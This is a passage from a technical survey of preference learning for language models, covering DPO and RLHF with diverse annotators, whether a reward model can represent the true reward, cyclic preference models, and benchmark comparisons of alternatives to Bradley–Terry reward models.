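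When the average does favour a response, pooling can still mislead ordinary DPO. Shirali and colleagues correct for this by approximating the pooled rate as

σ(D) + ½ · σ″(D) · V,

where D is now the average reward difference between the two responses, V is the variance of that difference across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Suppose half the population prefers a response by 2 and the other half is indifferent, so D and V are both 1. The true pooled rate is 69.0%. The correction gives 68.6%, whereas the uncorrected formula gives 73.1%. For the 30% minority with its gap of 10, V is about 25 and the approximation fails badly, giving 5% instead of 48.8%.

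No estimator in the broad class that Shirali and colleagues consider can recover V from anonymous labels. Estimating V requires at least a data set that links two comparisons by the same person. Shirali and colleagues use such data to train a model of how likely a person is to give any two answers together. They apply this model to the same pair twice to measure how much choice probabilities vary between people, then convert that variation into an estimate of V. In the example of the two halves, the formula gives 0.94 instead of the true 1.

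The correction is only approximate. An exact method exists if there are finitely many, equally common types and one person of each type labels every pair. The learner keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. If each type follows Bradley–Terry, the odds of unanimity for a over unanimity for b are the product of the types' individual odds, or

e^(number of types × average reward difference).

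DPO with a rescaled reward can recover the average from these odds, but it discards much of the data. If two types prefer a by 2 and a third prefers b by 2, all three agree only 10.5% of the time, so each usable comparison takes about 29 labels. Ten indifferent types would agree on one pair in 512 on average.

Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, a loss function that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to find the best policy reliably. Developers can use all the labels if they train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the data with the average and then run DPO, but this requires additional training and storage.

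### How much these methods gain over one reward

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on three simulated personalities, the second with exactly opposite tastes to the first. Each simulated person made a single choice. The table shows accuracy in predicting each personality's preferences:

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled DPO policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
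| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three improved the results for the two opposed personalities, as the theorem suggests, but most of the gap to the results with known personalities remained. Part of the improvement may reflect more data, because a choice among three contains more information than a choice between two.

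The gains nearly disappeared in a simulation based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, in which each simulated person answered 32 questions. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.0% for pooled DPO, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% when the country was known. EM-DPO did slightly worse than pooled DPO for Indonesia and Mexico, even though the evaluation favoured it by using whichever of its policies did best on each country's test data. Training one policy to limit the largest loss of any group had a clearer benefit. It reduced that loss from 3.18 with pooled DPO to 1.73.

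Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, they redrew the three types' labels for each pair until all three agreed, while the methods that pool annotators used one label per pair. The gain therefore does not show that the method is better with the same number of labels.

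None of these experiments tracks real annotators across comparisons. The poll answers come from real people, but the simulation draws each answer independently from the country's distribution, which erases stable differences between people in the same country. Shirali and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by estimating the rewards of different groups of respondents for 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the pooled ranking for 20% of the questions but the top option for only 9%, so the pooled winner was at least stable for most questions.

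### Bradley–Terry within each person

Most of these guarantees no longer require the population as a whole to follow Bradley–Terry, but they do require each annotator to follow it or another known curve. If an annotator sometimes judges by grammar and sometimes by fluency, pooling that person's judgments causes the same problems as pooling judgments from people who use different criteria.

The average reward also depends on inferring how strongly annotators prefer a response from how consistently they choose it. Suppose two annotators both prefer one response to another by a reward difference of 5, but one of them answers at random one time in ten. That annotator chooses the preferred response 94.4% of the time instead of 99.3%, and the fitted reward difference is 2.8 instead of 5. The average then gives the less careful annotator little more than half the influence of the other, although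 their preferences are equally strong.

Ordinary data cannot reveal such errors, because one person's labels on separate prompts form no loops. Those labels can still be enough to fit that person's k weights.

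## Whether neural reward models can represent the true reward

Even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and all share one true reward, r*, the standard guarantees still require r* to be realizable, meaning that it belongs to the reward class. This condition is demanding for a linear reward on fixed features, but it can look harmless for a network with billions of weights. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume a version that allows some error, and expect the error to be small for networks with more weights than are needed to fit the data.

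### Capacity, training and fixed features

Their condition covers only the pairs in the data set. The expectation is reasonable for those pairs, because a large enough network can give the compared responses almost any scores. A guarantee for the trained policy requires the class to contain a function that also scores the policy's own responses correctly, most of which no annotator has seen.

Whether any setting of a reward model's weights can produce the true reward depends on the network's capacity. More weights help, but a network that scores a text in one pass can do only a limited amount of computation. If people care whether a long program gives the right output, and checking this takes far more computation than one pass allows, no setting of the weights produces the true reward.

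Even if the right weights exist, training may not find them, because many settings of the weights fit the compared pairs equally well but score other inputs differently. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss generalize poorly to unseen inputs, mainly because the lengths of the network's internal vectors vary too much. It proposes a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero. The penalty changes which weights training finds, but not the network's capacity.

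A linear head on fixed features is much more restrictive than a fully trained network. If the only feature is length and people like medium-length answers best, no linear reward ranks short, medium and long answers correctly. A small network that takes length as its input can. This restriction applies only when developers train the final layer alone.

### The cost of a larger class

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, split the error of a fitted reward r̂ into two parts. Let ℓ(r) be the average log-likelihood of a reward r with unlimited data, and ℓₙ(r) its average log-likelihood on n comparisons. Then

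ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r̂) ≤ 2 · max |ℓ(r) − ℓₙ(r)| + min [ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r)],

where the maximum and minimum run over the reward class. The last term comes from misfit, and enlarging the class can only lower it. The other term comes from sampling error, and enlarging the class can only raise it.

Whether a larger class of reward models gives a better bound depends on the amount of data. In the earlier two-term bound for linear rewards, noise contributes about ½√(d/n) and misfit contributes e, before the factors that multiply both. If 100 features leave a misfit of two percentage points and 1,000 features leave one point, then with 10,000 comparisons the sum is 0.07 for the small class and 0.17 for the large one. The large class has the better bound only above about 1.2 million comparisons.

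Such bounds stop being informative for very large networks. The sampling term in Luo and colleagues' bound grows roughly as √(depth × number of weights / n), where n is the number of comparisons. With a billion weights and a million comparisons, the bound guarantees nothing. Reward models of this size can still predict new comparisons well. The explanation must lie in which weights training finds, because the bound must cover even the worst function in the class.

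### A convergence rate for networks on embeddings

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) proved a convergence rate for networks that score embeddings. The proof is in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the published version of their paper on the foundations of Bradley–Terry rewards. An embedding is a vector that a language model computes from a text, here with d coordinates scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

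The theorem addresses a puzzle about RLHF data. Estimating a separate score for each of N items takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but N responses to chat prompts typically come with only N/2. A network can manage with so few if responses with similar embeddings have similar rewards. Sun and colleagues assume that

- preferences follow Bradley–Terry, and the true reward is a function of the embedding;
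- this function has smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives that exist and stay bounded;
- very lopsided pairs are rare, so that the share of pairs in which a given response wins with probability below t is at most a constant times t^α, for some α between 0 and 1;
- the network is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, and its size grows with n at a prescribed rate;
- training ends close to the lowest loss that any network in the class achieves.

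The KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, with a cap on extreme values, is then at most a constant times

D · log²(n) · n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d)),

where D is the network's depth. The differences between fitted rewards also approach the true ones over a large part of the embedding space.

The exponent depends heavily on d. With α = 1, s = 2 and only ten coordinates, it is about −0.29. The error in the predicted probabilities shrinks roughly as the square root of the divergence, so halving that error takes about 128 times as many comparisons, before logarithmic factors, compared with four times as many for a linear reward. With 4,096 coordinates the exponent is about −0.001, and the logarithmic factors outweigh the improvement until n has more than a thousand digits. The theorem therefore shows that the fit converges but gives no useful estimate of how much data a real reward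 model needs. A much smoother reward would improve the exponent, although the constants in the proof grow rapidly with smoothness and dimension. Real embeddings may also vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates, but the theorem does not take this into account.

The other assumptions also differ from practice. If two texts with different true rewards have the same embedding, no network that takes only the embedding as input can assign them different rewards, so realizability depends partly on the embedding. Ordinary training does not make networks sparse, and nobody can check how close a large network is to the lowest possible loss. The guarantee also covers only pairs drawn from the same distribution as the data.

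Luo and colleagues bound the policy's loss directly, for a fixed set of responses and several known preference curves. Their rate worsens with dimension in the same way, but its exponent is up to three times as large when the best response rarely comes close to a tie with another. A clear lead makes the best response easy to identify even when the reward estimates are imprecise. Sun and colleagues want few lopsided pairs because near-unanimous votes give little information about the size of a reward gap.

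### The reward class behind DPO

DPO has no separate reward network, so its reward class depends on which policies the language model can express. To see how, take any reward r and define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

If we substitute this into the RLHF objective, average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), the objective for one prompt becomes

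β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_r, so π_r is the optimal policy. Read backwards, every policy π is optimal for the *implicit reward*

β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

The term β log Z(x) cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put the implicit reward directly into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy to minimize that loss.

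If the policy could be any probability distribution, the implicit rewards would include every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state the corresponding assumption that the policy class contains π_r for every reward within given limits. They call it standard and note that even the derivation of DPO needs it. Real language models cannot fully satisfy it because they have far fewer weights than there are possible responses.

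### Clean data and a reversed preference

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO performs the KL projection described earlier, projecting r* onto the set of implicit rewards. If r* is outside that set, the policy can end up worse than it was before DPO training.

In their example, responses a, b and c have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response probability 1/3. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. The true reward ranks both a and b above c, but no value of θ makes the implicit reward do so.

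Suppose annotators compare almost only a with c. Bradley–Terry implies that they prefer a 73.1% of the time, which the fit matches by setting βθ = 1. That pushes the implicit reward of b down to −1. The model then predicts that annotators prefer a to b 88.1% of the time, although the true rate is 26.9%. With β = 1 and unlimited data, the policies are as follows:

| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | Average true reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
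|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true reward | 9%, 66%, 25% | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between a and c | 54%, 16%, 30% | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| DPO, only a and c compared | 67%, 9%, 24% | 1.85 | 1.58 |

When most comparisons are between a and c, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward, even though the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the reference policy gives every response equal probability. The two-stage method uses the same restricted policy but still improves on the reference.

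The failure requires very uneven data. If the other two pairs are equally common, a–c comparisons must make up more than about 65% of the data before the preference reverses. Developers who sampled both responses independently from this reference policy would get all three pairs equally often, and DPO would rank b first. A one-weight policy is also an extreme case, and the theorem does not show how far a real language model's implicit rewards are from the true reward.

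### Adding the missing rewards with AuxDPO

Two-stage RLHF copes better with a restricted policy because many different rewards lead to the same policy. When β is large and the policy changes only slightly, adding δ to the reward leaves the RLHF policy unchanged exactly when

average of δ(x,y) · ∇log π₀(y|x) = 0,

where the average runs over prompts and the reference policy's responses, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A reward δ that meets this condition gives no weight a reason to move.

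AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an offset δ to each response's implicit reward in the loss and requires the offsets to meet the condition. The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. In the example the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so a and b must have equal offsets. The true rewards then split into

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1),

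with the implicit reward first and the offsets second. The policy favours b however often annotators compare each pair, as long as the comparisons link all three responses. At β = 1 its average reward is 2.20. This is below the 2.42 of two-stage RLHF because the argument is exact only for large β.

AuxDPO is looser in practice than in theory. It has two offsets per comparison, and usually far fewer comparisons than trainable weights, so in general only offsets of zero would meet the condition exactly, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues impose the condition approximately within each batch and keep the offsets from shrinking to zero.

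They trained three models with up to 8 billion weights and measured how often each gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The differences were largest for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs. In these tests, DPO changed accuracy relative to the untrained model by +14%, +14% and −8%, and AuxDPO by +32%, +43% and +18%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

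AuxDPO also did significantly better when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, where a restricted policy class should do the most harm. But the large gains came from training all the weights. The offsets might also compensate for noisy or inconsistent labels, so the gains do not measure how badly misspecified DPO is.

### When two-stage RLHF beats DPO

Gopalan and colleagues assume that the first stage of RLHF learns the reward accurately. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and compares the methods by true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited comparisons sampled from the reference policy, the result depends on which class is too small:

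| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both methods find the optimal policy |
| yes | no | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| no | yes | DPO finds the optimal policy, and RLHF can do worse |
| no | no | either method can do better |

When the reward network can express exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, because both fit the same reward and DPO's policy is already optimal for it. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the current policy, can outperform both in that case. When only the policy class is too small, online DPO cannot always close the gap between DPO and RLHF.

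Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more likely to be misspecified than rewards. A policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability of the first token must reflect the rewards of every possible continuation. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. However, developers often use a smaller network for the reward than for the policy. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT had 6 billion weights, while the largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion.

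The same complication can make DPO need more data even when both classes are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. The corresponding policy depends on many more because it must also account for the reference policy's likely second token. Reaching a fixed error takes on the order of k · log d comparisons for a reward model and d for DPO. With k = 10 and d = 4,096, that is about 83 comparisons versus 4,096, ignoring constants. The advantage requires a training method that favors sparse rewards, and ordinary reward-model training does not do so explicitly.

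Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million weights, and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. The results agreed with the theory when only one of the two was weak. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, a separate reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the number of pairs fell.

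### Several rewards with the same loss

When the class of reward models is large, the data may also fail to determine the reward. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that a single response missing from the data is enough to give the DPO loss several minimizers, only one of which matches the true reward.

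If the reference policy gives three responses *a*, *b* and *c* equally often, and annotators compare only *a* with *b*, the DPO loss does not depend on how often the trained policy gives *c*. When the reward of *a* is higher than that of *b* by 1 and β = 1, DPO requires the policy to give *a* about 2.7 times as often as *b*. A policy that gives *a* 0.73% of the time, *b* 0.27% and *c* 99% therefore has the same loss as the optimal policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves more generally that if the data leave out some responses, DPO has solutions that make all the sampled responses arbitrarily rare. A separate reward model has the same problem, because these data do not rule out a high score for *c*.

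Restricting the class can remove the ambiguity and still give the wrong answer. In the one-weight example, comparisons between a and c alone determine θ, and that value of θ reverses the preference between a and b.

Hong and colleagues found signs of the problem in practice. After DPO training, responses taken from unrelated prompts had implicit rewards not much lower than those of rejected responses, although people would almost never prefer them. Their method therefore contrasts each chosen response with both the rejected response and these unrelated ones, and they report better benchmark results than DPO. The underlying model has a unique best fit because it gives the probability that a response is the best of all possible responses. It applies the Plackett–Luce formula to every possible text at once, so it extends independence of irrelevant alternatives to an unlimited set that includes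 every near copy.

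## Training experiments that replace or keep Bradley–Terry

The theorems show how a Bradley–Terry fit can go wrong, but not how much this harms a trained system. Researchers have tried to find out by training reward models with and without the assumption. As with AuxDPO's gains, the results are hard to interpret because a new method usually differs from the old one in several ways, so it can perform better for reasons unrelated to misspecification. What can be concluded from an experiment depends largely on whether it changed the loss, the preference model or the data.

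### Classification instead of Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, not predict preference probabilities. The right order is enough for best-of-N selection, where a model generates N responses and the reward model chooses the best one, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the size of the reward gaps also matters.

Their alternative splits each pair, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one response alone. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

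They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two data sets, six levels of label noise and four amounts of data. The reward models were small networks or decision trees that took embeddings as input. An existing reward model served as the annotator. It labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred with probability σ(β · Δr), where Δr is the difference between the two responses' scores and β now stands for the annotator's reliability. They then used each trained reward model to choose one of 500 responses to each prompt, and scored the choice with the annotator model.

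Classification did better than Bradley–Terry overall, most clearly when the labels were noisy. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Error rates in the tests ranged from 5% to 38%.

The simulated labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with β times the annotator model's score as the true reward, yet Bradley–Terry training still lost in many settings. The networks may have been unable to express the true reward, but there were no cycles, disagreement or context effects. Therefore, an alternative's better performance than Bradley–Terry on real data is not by itself evidence that the preferences violate the model.

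Classification would not fix such a violation anyway. With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, a response's score is the log-odds of its average win rate, so classification ranks responses by that win rate, known as the Borda score. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same policy. Classification also ignores the strength of a response's opponents, so when the pairing is uneven, a good response compared only with other good ones gets a mediocre score.

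Changing which responses were paired had a large effect. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the labels unreliable. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1, annotators choose the better response only 67.5% of the time; a standard deviation of 2 raises this to 77.8%. Sun and colleagues therefore also paired responses to different prompts, which differ more in quality on average. The resulting reward models were better, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Real annotators might find it hard to compare a good poem with a good recipe, which the simulation could not test.

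### Ratings against preferences

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares Bradley–Terry with regression on human labels. Annotators rated each of two responses on a five-point scale and also said which they preferred and how strongly. The regression model predicts the helpfulness rating by least squares. It drops the logistic curve but, like Bradley–Terry, gives each response a single score, so neither model can represent cyclic preferences.

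The preference strength m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Besides the ordinary loss, the researchers tried two versions that use it:

- the margin loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m);
- the scaled loss, −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

They trained Llama 3.1 70B with each method and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with one response marked as better:

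| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

Moving the last model's weights further in the direction that training had moved them raised the score to 94.1%. The best single-stage versions of the two approaches differed by only 0.3 points, while using preference strength improved Bradley–Terry by 1.2 points.

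Besides making training efficient, scaling the loss changes the reward that the fit approaches. Suppose 30% of annotators call a much better than b, and 70% call b slightly better than a. Ordinary Bradley–Terry favours b. If the scaled loss gives "much better" a weight of 3 and "slightly better" a weight of 1, a's total is 0.9 and b's is 0.7, so the fit puts a ahead by log(0.9/0.7), or about 0.25. In principle, the scaled loss could recover some of the information about strong minority preferences that pooling discards.

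The experiment does not test this, because the researchers first removed most of the disagreement. They dropped 10% of pairs because the annotators' answers were too far apart and 22% because the average preference was close to zero. This filtering raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878. The results therefore apply to pairs with a fairly clear answer, where a single shared reward is most plausible.

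The reinforcement learning algorithm mattered far more than the loss. With the same reward model, a policy trained with PPO won 58.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while one trained with REINFORCE won 85.0%.

### Reward models that can represent cycles

A general preference model can read both responses together, but comparing K responses then takes on the order of K² evaluations, and the order of the two responses can affect the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In the smallest version the vector has two coordinates, v₁ and v₂, and

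log-odds of a over b = v₁(a) · v₂(b) − v₂(a) · v₁(b).

Swapping a and b only changes the sign, so the two probabilities sum to one. If v₂ equals 1 for every response, the formula becomes v₁(a) − v₁(b), which is Bradley–Terry.

Three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees can represent a cycle. The formula then gives the sine of the angle from a to b, so each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.866, or 70.4% of the time. This almost exactly matches the earlier cycle of 0.7s. Larger versions use more coordinates and sum several such terms, each with a weight that depends on the prompt. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for a fixed number of responses.

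Two coordinates are too few to represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three. In this model, a response beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it, and vectors that form a cycle never fit into one half-circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary reward:

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic part.

The cyclic part of the hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) has the form that Zhang and colleagues use. HRC can represent a dominant response by giving it a high reward r.

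Any log-odds can be split in this way, and the split is unique if the cyclic part must average to zero for every response. The reward is then the response's average log-odds against all responses, including itself, for which the log-odds are zero. In the earlier example, annotators prefer a to b 90% of the time, b to c 60% and c to a 60%. The rewards are 0.60 for a, −0.60 for b and 0 for c. The remainder is a cycle in which each response beats the next with log-odds of 1.00.

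Training does not enforce this condition. The model's cyclic part averages to zero if its vectors do, but in one trained model, where no vector was longer than 1, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the "cyclic" part may therefore contain some of the ordinary ranking.

### Results on constructed cycles

Both papers built cycles from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. In each cycle of three responses, the first beats the second on one quality, the second beats the third on another, and the third beats the first on yet another.

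Zhang and colleagues' vector model correctly predicted 100% of these preferences on all four data sets. Bradley–Terry scored 50.0% on one and about 62% to 63% on the others. A scalar reward can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 66.7%, so Bradley–Terry came close to the maximum on three of the data sets, though Zhang and colleagues compare its results to random guessing.

Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beats the other three. Models first learned to recognize the dominant response, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than a vector model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A vector model with two coordinates did not learn the cycle.

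These experiments confirm that the new models can learn cycles when the data contain them. The experimenters created the cycles by changing the criterion from pair to pair, so the results provide no evidence about how often cycles occur in people's preferences.

### Smaller gains on ordinary benchmarks

On ordinary benchmarks, the differences are much smaller. The table gives accuracy for models built on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the vector model and HRC, it shows the best result among several vector sizes, which slightly favours them.

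| Reward model | RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Bradley–Terry | 74.85% | 79.76% | 55.93% |
| 2B, vector model | 82.29% | 80.99% | 56.40% |
| 2B, HRC | – | 82.20% | 57.63% |
| 8B, Bradley–Terry | 90.56% | 90.46% | 70.10% |
| 8B, vector model | 91.90% | 91.14% | 70.08% |
| 8B, HRC | – | 91.99% | 70.95% |

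The vector model's largest lead, 7.44 points with the 2B model, shrank to 1.23 in the second set of runs, mostly because the Bradley–Terry baseline scored almost five points higher when Huang and colleagues trained it. The original lead therefore seems to have come mainly from a poorly trained baseline.

HRC's lead over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2 is 1.70 points for the 2B model and 0.85 for the 8B model. (The 1.23-point gain in the paper's abstract is over the vector model.) Part of this lead depends on a component that sets the weight of the cyclic part separately for each prompt. Replacing it with a fixed weight lowered the 2B model's score by 1.14 points. With larger vectors, the 8B model did better without that component, and it had its highest score of all, 71.25%, when its vectors could have any length. Design choices that have little to do with cycles can matter as much as the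 choice between HRC and Bradley–Terry.

Huang and colleagues also cite better results on the benchmark's "ties" section, where several answers are equally correct. All the scores in that section are multiples of 1/102, which implies 102 test items, so the 8B model's lead over Bradley–Terry (74.51% against 73.53%) is a single item.

### Policies trained with the new models

A better reward model should produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this with self-play. In each round the policy gives several answers to a prompt, the reward model compares them with each other, and training makes the answers that do well more likely. One version of the method averages win rates and the other averages log-odds. After three rounds, a GPT-4 judge compared the policies' answers with those of a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval:

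| Reward model size and average used | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, vector model | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, vector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, win rates | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, log-odds | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, win rates | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, log-odds | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The vector model had a higher raw win rate in every row but a lower one after correction for length. Its policies wrote answers 17% to 65% longer, so its raw advantage probably comes from length, which AI judges tend to reward.

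When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, Bradley–Terry and the vector model had about the same length-controlled rates. HRC raised the rate by 2.9 points over Bradley–Terry with the 2B reward model but by only 0.06 points with the 8B one.

HRC performed best when the weights of its two parts changed during training. In round t, the scalar part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t, which gives 2 and 0 in the first round and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. Training therefore starts with the scalar (Bradley–Terry) part alone, and the cyclic part never reaches half its normal weight. With the 8B reward model, this schedule reached a length-controlled rate of 41.9%, against 40.6% with constant weights. Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the rate to 38.7%. Most of the useful signal seems to be in the scalar part, although a higher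 weight on it also makes the predicted preferences more decisive.

### Keeping Bradley–Terry and improving the data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and tried to improve the labels. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them.

Curation had two stages. In the first, people checked labels under detailed guidelines, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code in programming answers. Language models labelled further pairs, using similar pairs that people had checked as examples. The next round concentrated on pairs similar to those that a reward model trained on the result got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining pairs without human help.

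The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% |
| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 2 27B | 71.2% |
| Best earlier open model, 70B | 73.8% |
| New model, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9% |
| New model, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2% |
| New model, Qwen3 8B | 79.3% |

A model with 1.7 billion weights outperformed the best earlier open model, which has about 40 times as many. The new models are also built on newer base models, so the data do not account for the whole improvement. But the improvement is several times larger than any reliable gain from replacing Bradley–Terry. Liu and colleagues also examined public variants of the 27B model that used other losses, and all of them had a lower average score than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

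The success of these models does not show that people's preferences follow Bradley–Terry. The second stage keeps a pair without relabelling it when a Bradley–Terry reward model is already confident about its label, so it favours data that a scalar reward fits. Detailed guidelines also specify which criterion applies to a pair, which removes one source of disagreement before training. The 8B model's accuracy is 93.7% on RewardBench but only 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. Disagreement among people may account for much of that gap, since no reward model could perfectly predict labels on which people disagree.

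### Removing cycles from judges' labels

Two groups removed cycles from AI judges' preferences before using them. Both report improvements, which suggests that many of the cycles were noise.

*ELSPR* describes a filter for training data. The judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compares every pair of responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. Within each group of responses linked by cycles, the filter ranks responses by their number of wins and discards every comparison that disagrees with this ranking. In a cycle of three responses, each has one win, so all three tie in the ranking and the filter discards all three comparisons.

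Filtering removed about 20% of the data. The researchers trained smaller judges on the full and the filtered data, and the share of responses involved in a cycle fell from 64.3% with the full data to 50.5% with the filtered data. Removing a random 20% brought no such improvement. These percentages can't be compared with the cycle rates in earlier sections, because a single three-response cycle among seven responses involves 43% of them, and ties can complete a cycle.

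Training on consistent labels naturally made the judge more consistent, but hardly more accurate. Its agreement with human annotators rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, a gain of around four questions on a test of about 650.

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed cycles from preferences when selecting answers. They treated preferences as arrows between responses and looked for the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. They then chose the response that ranked above the most others. Qwen2-72B wrote ten answers to each question on five benchmarks, and four models served as judges. Removing cycles improved the average score by 0.9 to 2.0 points, depending on the judge. Combining three small judges gave 54.9% without this step and 56.1% with it.

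The evidence for noise is strongest in programming and mathematics. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, its preferences contained at least one cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of mathematics problems. If only correctness matters, either all the answers in a cycle are equally good and the judge has no real preference among them, or the judge preferred a wrong answer to a correct one at least once. Removing cycles from these data therefore removes arbitrary choices or mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that their method probably recovers the true order if there are enough judges and each reverses a preference less than half the time, but their proof assumes that a true order exists.

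Preferences on open-ended questions can form cycles even when no judgment is mistaken. In an example from *ELSPR*, answer A ranks first for rigor, second for vividness and third for detail. Answer B ranks first for detail, second for rigor and third for vividness. Answer C ranks first for vividness, second for detail and third for rigor. If the better answer is the one that wins on two of the three criteria, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Filtering would delete these preferences along with the noise.

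The human comparisons cover only two responses per question, so they contain no cycles and could not reveal such a loss. The small gain in agreement is therefore compatible with both explanations. Having the judge repeat its comparisons would help distinguish them, because cycles caused by noise should often change direction, while those caused by conflicting criteria should recur.

### Generative and rubric-based reward models

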